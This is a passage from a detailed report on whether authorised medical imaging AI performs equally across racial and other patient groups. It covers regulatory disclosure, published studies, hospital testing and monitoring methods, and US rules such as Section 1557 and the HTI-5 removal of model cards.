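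Pulse oximeters offer a longer test of what advice from a regulator achieves. To see how far companies had followed the FDA's 2013 advice on including people with dark skin, Ferryman and colleagues at Johns Hopkins searched 767 oximeter clearance summaries for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Sleep Review reports the results, which appeared in *JAMA* in December 2024:

| Period | Summaries | With at least one term |
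|---|---|---|
| 1996–2012 | 412 | 4.1% |
| 2013–2015 | 87 | 13.8% |
| 2016–2024 | 268 | 25.0% |

The recommendation may have had some effect, but public concern about oximeters also grew over these years, and the study can't separate their effects. A word search is also a rough measure of compliance, because a company could have tested people with dark skin and left this out of the summary, or mentioned skin colour but tested too few people. Even so, three quarters of the summaries since 2016 did not mention a problem that clinicians had been reporting since the 1990s. Those that did often described the volunteers' skin only as "dark" or "light".

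### The confidential file

Defenders of the present system can reply that all these audits measured what companies published, while regulators see far more. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the page that hosts the list, warns that summaries omit most of what an application may contain. Kikuchi and colleagues acknowledge that the Japanese regulator's review reports may hold details missing from the inserts.

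This reply is correct but incomplete. DeepHealth ran subgroup analyses and published none of the figures, and other companies may have run analyses that they never mentioned. The audit by Lin and colleagues therefore doesn't show that 91% of AI devices reached the market without a check for bias, and nobody outside the FDA and the companies knows the true share.

But the reply doesn't help a hospital much. The hospital learns that a reviewer saw the figures but not what they were, and the FDA can clear a device despite a weak result for a small group.

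The FDA has also become less specific about what its review covers. When the list had 950 devices, the agency said the review included "appropriate study diversity", according to AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*. The 2025 version of the page refers to "study appropriateness" instead. The review itself may not have changed, but buyers can no longer cite the page's assurance about diversity.

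The law also doesn't clearly require companies to keep these figures secret. The legal definition of a 510(k) summary, reproduced by Lexaris, covers the safety and effectiveness data that support the decision, "including all adverse safety and effectiveness information". A tool's sensitivity in Black women is information about effectiveness. If a company had filed a 510(k) statement instead of a summary, it would have to send that figure to anyone who asked, unless it could show that the figure was a trade secret or confidential commercial information, which seems hard to argue for a single measure of accuracy. So in most cases the figures are probably missing because the company chose to leave them out and the FDA accepted the summary.

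A company with good subgroup results has a commercial reason to publish them, so their absence is a mild warning sign. But a company may also withhold results for small groups because their wide confidence intervals can look bad even if the tool works well.

### Choosing a product from an incomplete record

Missing subgroup results don't show whether a tool works equally well across groups, so a hospital should ask for them before it signs a contract. For each group, it needs the number of patients with and without the disease, the sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, and the share of scans the tool rejected. If the company filed a 510(k) statement, the hospital can cite the 30-day commitment. If the company filed a summary and considers the rest confidential, the hospital can offer to sign a confidentiality agreement.

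The request should specify the software version. 康 points out that hospitals need to make sure the version they use is the one the FDA cleared. Results from an older version may not hold for a newer one, and a company may have had several versions cleared in quick succession, as DeepHealth did.

The hospital should also avoid penalising companies for publishing subgroup results. Suppose one company reports a sensitivity of 90% overall and 84% in Black women, with an interval from 78% to 90%. A competitor reports 91% overall and "similar" results across groups. The competitor's gap could be just as large or larger, even though its report looks better. If hospitals routinely chose the second product, companies would learn to publish less. It is better to ask the competitor for its figures and count a refusal against it.

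### Disclosure rules that would help

The FDA could settle much of this by changing the regulation on 510(k) summaries. It could require a table showing, for each main group, the number of patients with and without the disease and the results with their confidence intervals. A company with no results for a group would have to write "not tested". Otherwise, it could avoid publishing a bad result by not running the test. If a new version of a device relied on subgroup results from an older one, the company would have to reprint them.

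The FDA's *Evaluation and Reporting of Age-, Race-, and Ethnicity-Specific Data* (2017) already covers reporting in public summaries, and the agency's draft guidance on AI devices includes a sample summary with results by race. Both are nonbinding, and experience with oximeters suggests that many companies would ignore advice alone.

Such a rule would work only if new versions still needed a summary. The exemption that Harrison.ai requested would have let some companies with an earlier clearance release new products without a 510(k), and so without a summary. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the FDA refused the request partly because of the limits of monitoring after sale.

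The EU could extend its public summaries to diagnostic software in classes IIa and IIb. Kikuchi and colleagues recommend that Japanese package inserts include the demographics of the training and test data and the results for each group.

Companies could object that results for four Pacific Islander women might mislead readers or even identify a patient. The regulator could let them combine very small groups or write "too few to estimate", which would still be more informative to a hospital than "similar". The extra cost would be small for a company that had already done the analysis for its submission. Even if the test was small, a hospital could see from the published table which patient groups the company had included, and how many people were in each.

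## Comparing the approval evidence with performance in clinical use

A buyer who finds no subgroup results in the public record can still look for studies of the tool in real patients, which exist for a few products, mostly in breast screening. But many of the best-known findings of racial bias in medical AI come from research models, which academics build for experiments and no regulator has authorised. Bias in a research model is a good reason to check a commercial product for the same fault, but it does not show that the product has it.

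### The 2026 review of racial disparities

Ojukwu, Mamah and colleagues (2026), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, searched five databases for evidence on imaging AI in the United States. They selected 27 studies from 680 records and concluded that several showed lower sensitivity or more missed disease in minority patients, particularly Black and Hispanic patients. They did not calculate an average gap because the studies used different measures and many reported too few figures for each group.

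Few of the 27 studies compare a tool's accuracy between racial groups. Six are themselves reviews. Five concern access to care, such as how long children wait in emergency departments or which men get a prostate scan, and don't test a diagnostic tool. Ojukwu and colleagues meant to exclude studies of only children and studies of tools without FDA clearance, but the final set includes both. They acknowledge the problem with uncleared tools and advise readers to interpret the findings cautiously.

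The stronger studies differ on the direction of the gap. In 2021 Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained research models on large public collections of chest X-rays and counted how often the models labelled a sick patient as healthy. The models made this error more often for women, Black patients and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Software had extracted the diagnoses used for scoring from radiologists' reports, so faulty labels could explain part of the gap.

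*A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray* describes a Minnesota team's test of its own COVID-19 model in 12 hospitals. In the 2022 journal version, the team reported higher sensitivity in Asian and Black patients than in white patients.

Koo and colleagues, at the Mount Sinai health system in New York, tested AI support for breast ultrasound and saw no evidence of racial bias. Diagnostic Imaging's *New Study Shows Viability of Adjunctive AI for Breast Ultrasound* reports 60 false positives with the software in their preliminary results, compared with 105 for radiologists without it. Ojukwu and colleagues nevertheless cite this study to support their statement that researchers have found substantial racial differences.

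The review does not establish whether authorised imaging tools work as well for Black or Hispanic patients as for other patients, because so few of its studies tested an authorised tool by race.

### Breast screening with authorised products

There is much better evidence on the breast software of DeepHealth, the company that makes Saige-Dx. Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*, compared mammograms taken before and after 109 American sites introduced DeepHealth Breast AI, 579,583 in total. After the introduction, radiologists read each mammogram with the software's marks. If the software marked a mammogram as suspicious but the radiologist did not recall the woman for more tests, a breast specialist reviewed it. Specialists reviewed 8% of mammograms in this way.

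The last column of the table is the increase in recalls divided by the increase in cancers found, calculated from the published figures.

| Group | Mammograms with AI | Cancers found per 1,000, before | Cancers found per 1,000, with AI | Relative increase (95% interval) | Extra recalls per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 53,741 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 20% (4 to 40) | 6 |
| Hispanic | 44,753 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 22% (1 to 47) | 14 |
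| White | 70,320 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 22% (9 to 37) | 4 |
| Other or undeclared | 40,077 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 23% (3 to 46) | 3 |
| Dense breasts, any race | 93,497 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 23% (11 to 36) | 8 |

Louis and colleagues found that radiologists using the new workflow detected about a fifth more cancers in every racial group. The improvement did not differ significantly between groups, but the study was too small to rule out a difference. It was planned to detect an improvement within each group, which takes fewer patients than comparing improvements between groups. The ratio of the change in Black women to the change in white women is 0.99, with a 95% interval from about 0.82 to 1.19, so the true benefit could be noticeably smaller or larger for Black women.

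For each extra cancer they found, radiologists recalled about 14 more women among Hispanic patients and four more among white patients. Chance could explain much of this difference because there were few extra cancers, but the difference deserves another study.

The study's follow-up was too short to count the cancers that radiologists missed, so the workflow's sensitivity by race cannot be calculated from it. Something other than the workflow may also have changed between the two periods. Seven of the nine authors worked for DeepHealth, and the data are not available to other researchers.

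Oberije, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, simulated a different use of commercial AI in Britain, where screening programmes have two people read each mammogram. In the simulation, the software replaced the second reader whenever its result matched the first reader's. Across 306,839 stored cases, detection fell from 9.9 to 9.6 cancers per 1,000 in white women and from 8.0 to 7.9 in other women. Both results passed a non-inferiority test that allowed a relative loss of 5%.

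Oberije and colleagues argue that AI should be compared with current care, which already gives unequal results. Without AI, 19.6% of the white women recalled by readers had cancer, compared with 17.5% of the other women recalled, and the simulated workflow kept roughly the same pattern. Comparison with current care is a reasonable standard for replacing a reader, though it accepts any existing inequality. The ethnic data came from one London centre, and the test combined 33,505 cases in Asian women with 19,273 in Black women and a smaller mixed group, so good results in one group could hide poor results in another. Several authors worked for the companies behind the software.

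One American study did find a racial gap with commercial software. Nguyen, Ren and colleagues (*Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm*, 2024) ran the software on nearly 5,000 three-dimensional mammograms from women without cancer. It raised more false alarms for Black women and for women aged 71 to 80 (Iversen, *AI produces more mammo false positives on Black patients, older patients*, 2024). Because none of the women had cancer, the study could not measure missed cancers. Nguyen and colleagues also tested the software without radiologists, who can dismiss false alarms. Their review might explain why Louis and colleagues saw similar relative increases in recalls for Black women (5.6%) and white women (5.0%), but the two teams may also have tested quite different software.

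### Eye, skin and chest tools

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, and screening programmes photograph the eye to look for this damage. Researchers in London invited 25 companies with CE-marked software for detecting it to join an independent test, and eight accepted, according to AOP's *UK researchers test performance of AI algorithms for the detection of diabetic* (2025). The test used 1.2 million images from 202,886 screening visits in north-east London, one of the most diverse parts of the country. The companies could not see the human graders' decisions, which served as the reference standard.

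The researchers found high sensitivity for the more serious stages of disease. In Digital Health's *The case for scaling AI in screening for disease*, the team's leader puts accuracy for sight-threatening disease at 96% to 99%. The researchers also reported consistent performance across age, sex, ethnicity and neighbourhood deprivation. This is some of the best evidence of equal performance for any authorised AI tool, but it covers only the eight companies that agreed to take part, and a company with doubts about its software had an obvious reason to decline.

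The evidence on skin cancer is much more limited. DERM is the tool that NICE supported while the NHS collected more data, including data on black and brown skin. Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at a hospital in north-west England. DERM's sensitivity was 95.3% (interval 90.5% to 98.1%), compared with 88.5% for dermatologists, and its specificity was 21%, compared with 61% for dermatologists. These figures cover only lesions that doctors biopsied, so they exclude any cancer that both the software and the doctors dismissed.

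Only four of the 1,230 lesions came from patients recorded as African and 16 from patients recorded as Asian, far too few to estimate DERM's sensitivity in either group. The problem is worse because DERM does not assess lesions on the palms or soles, which account for a larger share of melanomas in people with dark skin than in people with light skin. A hospital could therefore use DERM for months and learn almost nothing about the gap that NICE identified.

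*Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (2025) tested Lunit Insight CXR, which Lunit developed for adults, on children's chest X-rays. The software performed significantly better at ages 7 to 14 than at ages 2 to 6. The researchers suspect that it mistook the thymus, a gland that is large in small children, for an enlarged heart. Performance across all ages was still acceptable.

### The Swedish mammography trial

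None of these studies assigned patients at random to care with or without AI. Researchers in Sweden did so for breast screening and also counted the cancers that screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 105,934 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas. The software was Transpara, which is authorised in both Europe and the United States, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

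The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. An increase in cancers found at screening can be misleading, because some of the extra cancers may grow too slowly to ever cause harm. A fall in interval cancers would be better evidence that screening was catching dangerous tumours earlier.

There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the top of the interval is just below that limit. The trial therefore showed that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse by this measure, but not that it prevents interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) nevertheless presents the 12% difference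 as a reduction due to AI. Sensitivity rose from 73.8% without AI to 80.5% with it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

Gommers and colleagues reported sensitivity by age, breast density and type of cancer. Sensitivity improved consistently across age and density groups. It also improved for invasive cancers, but not for cancers still confined to the milk ducts or lobules where they began. The researchers did not collect data on ethnicity, so they could not compare sensitivity between ethnic groups. They also used only one AI system and one type of mammography machine, in one country.

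Even with data on ethnicity, the trial would have been too small to compare interval cancers by ethnic group. A group that made up a tenth of the women would have had about nine interval cancers without AI and eight with it. Sensitivity would have been easier to compare because it also counts cancers found at screening, but such a group would have had about 40 cancers, so the result would still have been imprecise.

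The missing comparison matters because, in the Swedish programme, women with low scores from the software were checked by one radiologist instead of two. If the software gave low scores to cancers in one group of women, those women would have both a less sensitive tool and fewer radiologists checking its results. There is no evidence that this happened, but the trial cannot rule it out.

An even larger but non-randomized German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), covers 463,094 women, of whom 260,739 had AI-supported screening. German studies are unlikely to settle the question about ethnicity. Clinics there are not routinely permitted to record patients' ethnic background, according to *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (2025), a study of two eye-screening tools.

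### Why equal performance may not last elsewhere

A tool can perform equally well for two groups at one hospital and unequally at the next, without any change to the software. One reason is that hospitals see different patients. Suppose a tool finds 95% of large tumours and 75% of small ones. At the test hospital, half the tumours in each group are large, so sensitivity is 85% in both. At a second hospital, doctors refer one group late, when 70% of tumours are large, and the other early, when only 30% are. Sensitivity there is 89% in the group referred late and 81% in the group referred early.

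Other illnesses can have a similar effect. *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities* (2024) reports that the AI had an AUC of 0.90 in patients without HIV and 0.83 in patients with it. Radiologists also found only 66% of tuberculosis cases in patients with HIV, compared with 83% in the others, so tuberculosis was probably harder to see in patients with HIV. A company that tested such a tool where HIV is rare would overestimate its performance where HIV is common.

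The alert threshold may also suit one population but not another. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (2025) set the thresholds of three AI systems using data only from women aged 40 to 49, then applied them to women of all screening ages. False positives more than doubled for every system.

Equipment can matter even more. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested iCAD's CE-marked ProFound AI on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. With the same threshold for all machines, the software detected 90.5% of cancers in images from Siemens and GE machines but only 65.7% in images from Philips machines. An iCAD executive told the researchers that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

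The Philips mammograms included only 35 cancers, so the interval for sensitivity runs from 48% to 81%. But the software also gave Philips mammograms much lower scores in general, and there were 5,764 of them, so the difference is hard to attribute to chance. A separate threshold for Philips raised sensitivity to 77%. The researchers suggest that some programmes may have to stop using AI on certain machines.

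Shortcuts based on a patient's race or age are another reason that a tool's performance in clinical use can differ from its approval evidence. Yang, Zhang and colleagues studied these shortcuts in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), using research models that read X-rays and images of skin and eyes. Models that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger performance gaps between groups. The researchers could correct these gaps on data from the original source, but the corrections often failed on data from elsewhere. Models that encoded the least demographic information tended to stay fairest in new settings.

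Follow-up work has mainly examined other research models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a general chest X-ray model on images from another country. For 31 of the 48 findings checked, the rate of missed disease differed between men and women by more than five percentage points. Age gaps were larger, though some may be based on very few patients. One 100-point gap was for breathing tubes in the neck, which appeared in only 163 images.

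Performance gaps in research models do not always disadvantage minority patients. In *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity* (2026), a model that detects blocked airways from chest X-rays had a sensitivity 32 points lower in Asian patients than in white patients, but its specificity was 14 points higher. The model predicted disease less often in Asian patients, and the disease was also less common among them. In *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (2025), a mammography model's missed abnormalities were somewhat more likely to be in white patients. Race no longer predicted its false alarms once the researchers adjusted for other characteristics of the patients and images.

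Yang's work implies that even if a company has corrected its model for bias and shown that the correction worked, a hospital still needs to know whether the test used data from other sites. Hospitals have little published evidence on this for authorised products.

### How clinicians change the result

Most authorised tools advise a clinician, so their effect on patients depends on what the clinician does with the advice. Automation bias can be strong even among specialists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms with what they believed was AI advice. The most experienced rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the advice was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. If a tool is wrong more often in one patient group, automation bias leads clinicians to repeat more of its errors in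 that group.

In the DERM study, the software named the exact diagnosis correctly in only 28.6% of biopsied lesions for which no dermatologist had first reviewed its output, compared with 61.6% for dermatologists. Earnshaw and colleagues suggest that the software should report only whether a lesion is probably malignant, premalignant or benign. Doctors would then still benefit from its high sensitivity but see fewer wrong diagnoses.

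Clinicians can also create a gap by overriding the software selectively, for example by dismissing alerts more readily for patients who do not fit the textbook picture of a disease.

In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin diseases across skin tones* (2024), Groh and colleagues asked 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors in 39 countries to diagnose skin disease from photographs, first without AI advice and then with it. Without advice, both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. The research AI system was about equally accurate on both.

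AI advice improved the overall accuracy of both kinds of doctor by more than a third. But among primary care doctors, the accuracy gap between light and dark skin widened by about five points, because the advice helped them on both skin tones but more on light skin. This was an online experiment with photographs, so doctors could not examine the patient or ask questions. It still shows that software can be equally accurate across skin tones without making the doctors who use it equally accurate.

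Even a correct alert helps only if the patient gets the next test. In a study that Ojukwu and colleagues reviewed, Schut and colleagues found that minority patients were less likely to complete the recommended follow-up after a scan happened to show a lung nodule. If AI flags 90% of dangerous nodules in two groups, but 80% of the flagged patients in one group and 60% in the other return for the follow-up scan, doctors will catch 72% of these nodules in the first group and 54% in the second. A better algorithm would do little to narrow this gap. The hospital would need to help more patients return, for example with reminders or transport.

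### When missing data passes for evidence

A tool can look harmful in a small subgroup when it may not be. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) compared a Google system with the first human reader in the NHS. The AI failed the non-inferiority test for sensitivity in two subgroups. Among women from the most deprived tenth of neighbourhoods, its sensitivity was seven points higher than the reader's, but the group had so few cancers that the interval ran from 10 points worse to 24 points better. Among women of mixed ethnicity, its sensitivity was 4.8 points lower, with an interval from 16 points lower to no difference. Neither result shows that the AI harmed these women, but the results don't support the paper's conclusion that there were "no concerning disparities", at least for women of mixed ethnicity.

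Companies and researchers more often treat a lack of data as evidence of safety. The manufacturer Hologic announced that its software gave similar results for all races and ethnicities in a study of 7,519 patients (AuntMinnieEurope, *Hologic promotes research on AI breast cancer detection*). A study of that size can still include very few cancers in any one group. In *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* (2025), researchers found no significant difference by race among 202 patients, but rightly called the sample small and asked for larger studies. Louis and colleagues recorded no adverse events, which is weak reassurance about missed cancers.

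The best-supported finding for authorised products is that equipment and age can change performance substantially. There is also good evidence that AI can help radiologists find more breast cancers in Black, Hispanic and white women, but not yet that it misses an equally low proportion of cancers in each group. In eye screening, the London test makes a large gap in performance between ethnic groups unlikely for the eight systems tested.

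There is good reason to suspect that authorised skin tools perform worse on dark skin, but this has not been confirmed. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (2025) combined 18 studies of AI systems and found that accuracy tended to be lower on darker skin. The Manchester-area figures for DERM are compatible with either a serious gap or no gap, so a clinic that treats many patients with dark skin should not rely on DERM's overall sensitivity of 95%.

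## Testing and monitoring a tool in the hospital

When neither the public record nor published studies show how a tool performs for a hospital's own patients, the hospital has to find out itself. It can first get the manufacturer's subgroup results, then test the tool on stored records, run it silently on live data, set the alert threshold, switch it on, and keep comparing its performance across patient groups.

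Suppose a hospital wants software that looks for brain bleeds on head CT scans and moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's queue. The hospital does 12,000 head scans a year, and 720 of them show a bleed. The manufacturer reports a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 90% but gives no results by race.

Besides asking for the missing results, the hospital should negotiate a contract that lets it test the software on its own patients, requires notice before every update, and specifies who will monitor performance and what data each side will provide.

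### A test on stored scans

The hospital first checks that the manufacturer did not train the software on any of last year's scans. It then runs the software on those scans and compares the software's flags with the radiologists' final reports. It also looks for patients whose scan the radiologist reported as clear but who came back with a bleed a few days later, since the radiologist and the software may both have missed it.

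Before looking at any results, the hospital decides that the whole confidence interval for sensitivity must lie above 80% in every group with at least 50 bleeds.

| Group | Scans | Bleeds | Flagged | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7,500 | 450 | 414 | 92% | 89% to 94% |
| Black | 3,000 | 180 | 162 | 90% | 85% to 94% |
| Hispanic | 1,300 | 78 | 70 | 90% | 81% to 95% |
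| Native American | 200 | 12 | 9 | 75% | 43% to 95% |

The software passes in the three larger groups. For Native American patients, the result is too uncertain to count as a pass or a failure. If the true sensitivity were 92%, the software would miss three or more of 12 bleeds about 6% of the time. Missing that many is unusual enough to follow up, but it does not establish a gap.

The easiest next step is for a radiologist to look at the three scans where the software missed a bleed. If all three came from the same old scanner, the hospital should check that scanner's results for every patient. If the bleeds were tiny, it should check whether the software also misses tiny bleeds in other patient groups.

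The hospital also needs more cases. Finding 90 bleeds in Native American patients would take more than seven years, so it is better to pool records with other hospitals that use the same version. Suppose the pooled records contain 90 bleeds and the software flagged 79, a sensitivity of 88% with an interval from 79% to 94%. A sensitivity as low as 75% looks unlikely, although the lower end of the interval is just below the hospital's 80% floor. The pooled figure could hide a problem at one hospital, so the hospitals should compare their results before combining them.

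In the meantime, the hospital could start using the software with a safeguard, such as a rule that a radiologist reads every unflagged head scan within an hour. This rule protects Native American patients without treating anyone differently by race, and also helps other patients whose bleeds the software misses.

### Silent running and the alert threshold

During a silent run, the software analyses live scans but staff do not see its output. Hiding the output prevents alerts from changing the care that the hospital is trying to measure. If a nurse sees a sepsis alert and treats the patient early enough to prevent sepsis, the alert can look like a false alarm in the records.

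A three-month silent run would include about 180 bleeds, only three of them in Native American patients, so it adds little to the comparison of sensitivity. Its main use is to find faults in the connection between the software and the hospital's systems. For example, the software may process archived scans but reject live ones from a satellite clinic that sends some images late. If it rejects 15% of the clinic's scans and has 90% sensitivity on the rest, it will flag only about 76% of the clinic's bleeds. If most of the clinic's patients are Hispanic, the fault will create a gap in detection between ethnic groups.

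The hospital can also use these months to choose a threshold. At the manufacturer's setting, the software would raise about 1,780 alerts a year, or five a day, and 37% of them would be correct. If a lower threshold raised sensitivity from 91% to 95% but cut specificity from 90% to 82%, the software would flag 29 more bleeds a year and raise about 900 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how quickly radiologists can dismiss a false alarm and whether they would start to ignore the alerts.

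A separate threshold for each scanner can be sensible, as it was for the Philips mammography machines in the Swiss study. Separate thresholds by race are much harder to defend, because staff would have to classify patients by race, and race would become a factor in each patient's care.

### Going live and knowing when to stop

Once staff can see the alerts, the hospital should record which ones they dismiss and how long urgent patients in each group wait. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on federal AI policy, gives an example from Medicare's WISeR pilot, where AI helps decide whether the programme will pay for a treatment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Calculating that difference requires a record of both decisions.

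Monthly sensitivity figures for a subgroup are mostly noise. The hospital in the example sees about 15 bleeds a month in Black patients, so one extra miss lowers that month's sensitivity by nearly seven points. Over six months, the hospital sees about 90 of these bleeds, and at 90% sensitivity the software should miss about nine. The hospital could investigate whenever the software misses 15 or more in six months. If sensitivity were still 90%, this rule would cause a false alarm in about 3% of six-month periods. If sensitivity had fallen to 80%, the rule would detect the drop about four times in five.

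The hospital should write its stopping rules before the software goes live, name a person who can switch it off, and make sure staff can return to the old queue the same day. Good reasons to stop at once include a serious injury linked to a missed alert, an unannounced update and a sudden rise in rejected scans. A confirmed fall in sensitivity in one group is a harder decision, because the software may still help everyone else. If a scanner is the cause, the hospital can switch the software off for that scanner. If there is no technical cause, it has to decide whether a safeguard is enough or to stop using the software for everyone.

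### How many hospitals test their tools

A January 2025 paper in *Health Affairs* by Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and most of these hospitals got them from the company that supplied their health record system. Among the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data, but only 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals were more likely to test if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or built their own models.

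*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, a federal data brief from September 2025, reports higher figures from the 2024 round of the survey. It found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Of these, 82% evaluated it for accuracy, 74% evaluated it for bias, and 79% evaluated or monitored it after introducing it. Part of the rise may come from differences in how the two analyses counted hospitals that tested only some of their models.

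Both sets of figures are probably too high, because hospitals described their own work and could report an evaluation for bias whether they had run a planned test with confidence intervals or only met to discuss the vendor's brochure. The brief also found that 86% of hospitals in larger systems used predictive AI but only 37% of independent ones did, which shows how strongly resources matter. An independent hospital buying its first tool may have no statistician and no sister hospital to borrow records from.

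### The civil rights rule on decision support

American hospitals have one federal duty on bias that applies whether or not a tool is a medical device. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The federal health department, HHS, applied the ban to clinical tools in a 2024 regulation, 45 CFR 92.210. The regulation covers almost every hospital because it applies to any provider that receives Medicare payments (DLA Piper, 2024).

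The rule covers tools that support clinical decisions, whether automated or not, so it includes a paper flowchart as well as an AI model. The rule excludes software for scheduling, billing codes, supplies and staffing, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*.

The regulation prohibits discrimination through these tools on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. Hospitals also have an "ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts" to identify the tools they use that have inputs measuring any of those characteristics (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). For each such tool, a hospital must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. The duties to identify tools and reduce risk have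 applied since May 2025.

The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs. It covers a sepsis model that uses the patient's age, but it might not cover the brain bleed software, which receives only images, even though AI can recognise race from images alone. The general prohibition still applies to both tools, but a hospital that checked only those with a listed input could overlook many of the imaging products discussed so far.

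HHS has not defined "reasonable efforts". Its civil rights office confirms in a letter to covered organisations about AI that the rule does not prescribe particular steps for finding risks, and McDermott Will & Emery note that there is no set frequency for checks. Mintz (2024) lists some factors the office may consider, including whether the hospital has a process for evaluating its tools, such as asking the developer for information, reading the medical literature or analysing complaints. Small hospitals are not exempt, but Epstein Becker Green quotes the office as saying that size and resources "will factor into the reasonableness" of their efforts.

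A hospital that had written to the manufacturer, run the test described above and followed up the 12 Native American cases would have a strong defence. But a hospital could probably defend itself with much less, such as a letter to the developer and a short literature search. The rule does not expressly require a test on local patients, and it sets no limit on the difference between groups.

The rule was still in force in December 2026, except for the provisions that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity, which a federal court in Mississippi struck down in October 2025. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the rest remains in force, and HHS (2026) told hospitals in June that the core protections were still in effect.

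A second change may matter more for AI. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) covers a new HHS rule under Title VI, the civil rights law on race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. HHS will no longer use disparate impact, a policy's unequal effects regardless of intent, to find discrimination under that law. The unequal effects of biased software are usually unintended. Section 1557 builds on Title VI, so the civil rights office may become less willing to act when a tool is less accurate for some racial groups, although the text of 92.210 has not changed.

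### The model card rule and its removal

Hospitals have been able to get some of the information they need through a programme that certifies health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, runs it. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

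Since January 2025, a rule called HTI-1 has required developers of certified software to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply. This "model card" covers who developed and funded the tool, which patients it is for, its training data, its known risks, how the developer validated it and how well it performs, including on measures of fairness. Developers also have to manage the tool's risks and keep the information up to date. The rule sets no minimum performance, and a developer that has no fairness results from outside data can comply by marking them as unavailable. A hospital committee can still learn from the card that nobody has tested the tool's fairness on outside data.

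These duties are about to end. ONC released a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives its effective date as 28 December 2026, with a few amendments following on 1 January. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* describes the original proposal to remove 34 of the programme's 60 criteria. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final rule removes 14 and revises seven. However, ONC kept its proposed cut to AI transparency in full. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) confirms that the rule removes the model cards, the duty to maintain them and the risk management requirements.

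ONC's reasons, as Nonalgorithmic summarises them, were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. The proposal had also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit, according to Reed Smith. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health record software, welcomed several of the changes while it was still studying the final rule.

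The first reason is true but not very persuasive. A large majority of public comments on the model cards opposed removing them, and some commenters pointed out that the main readers are the staff who choose and oversee a hospital's software. Those staff need the information once before a purchase and again after an update, so how often doctors open the card at the bedside is a poor measure of its value. HHS's savings estimate of $1.55 billion covers the whole rule, so it is also hard to weigh the savings from removing the cards against the loss.

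Many of the tools in health records fall outside FDA review, as the Epic sepsis model did when hospitals adopted it. For those tools, only the nondiscrimination rule remains, and under it a hospital may show reasonable efforts by asking the developer for information. HTI-5 removes the developer's federal obligation to have that information ready. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and request them again with every update. A large health system can insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

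### Accreditation guidance and a Texas law

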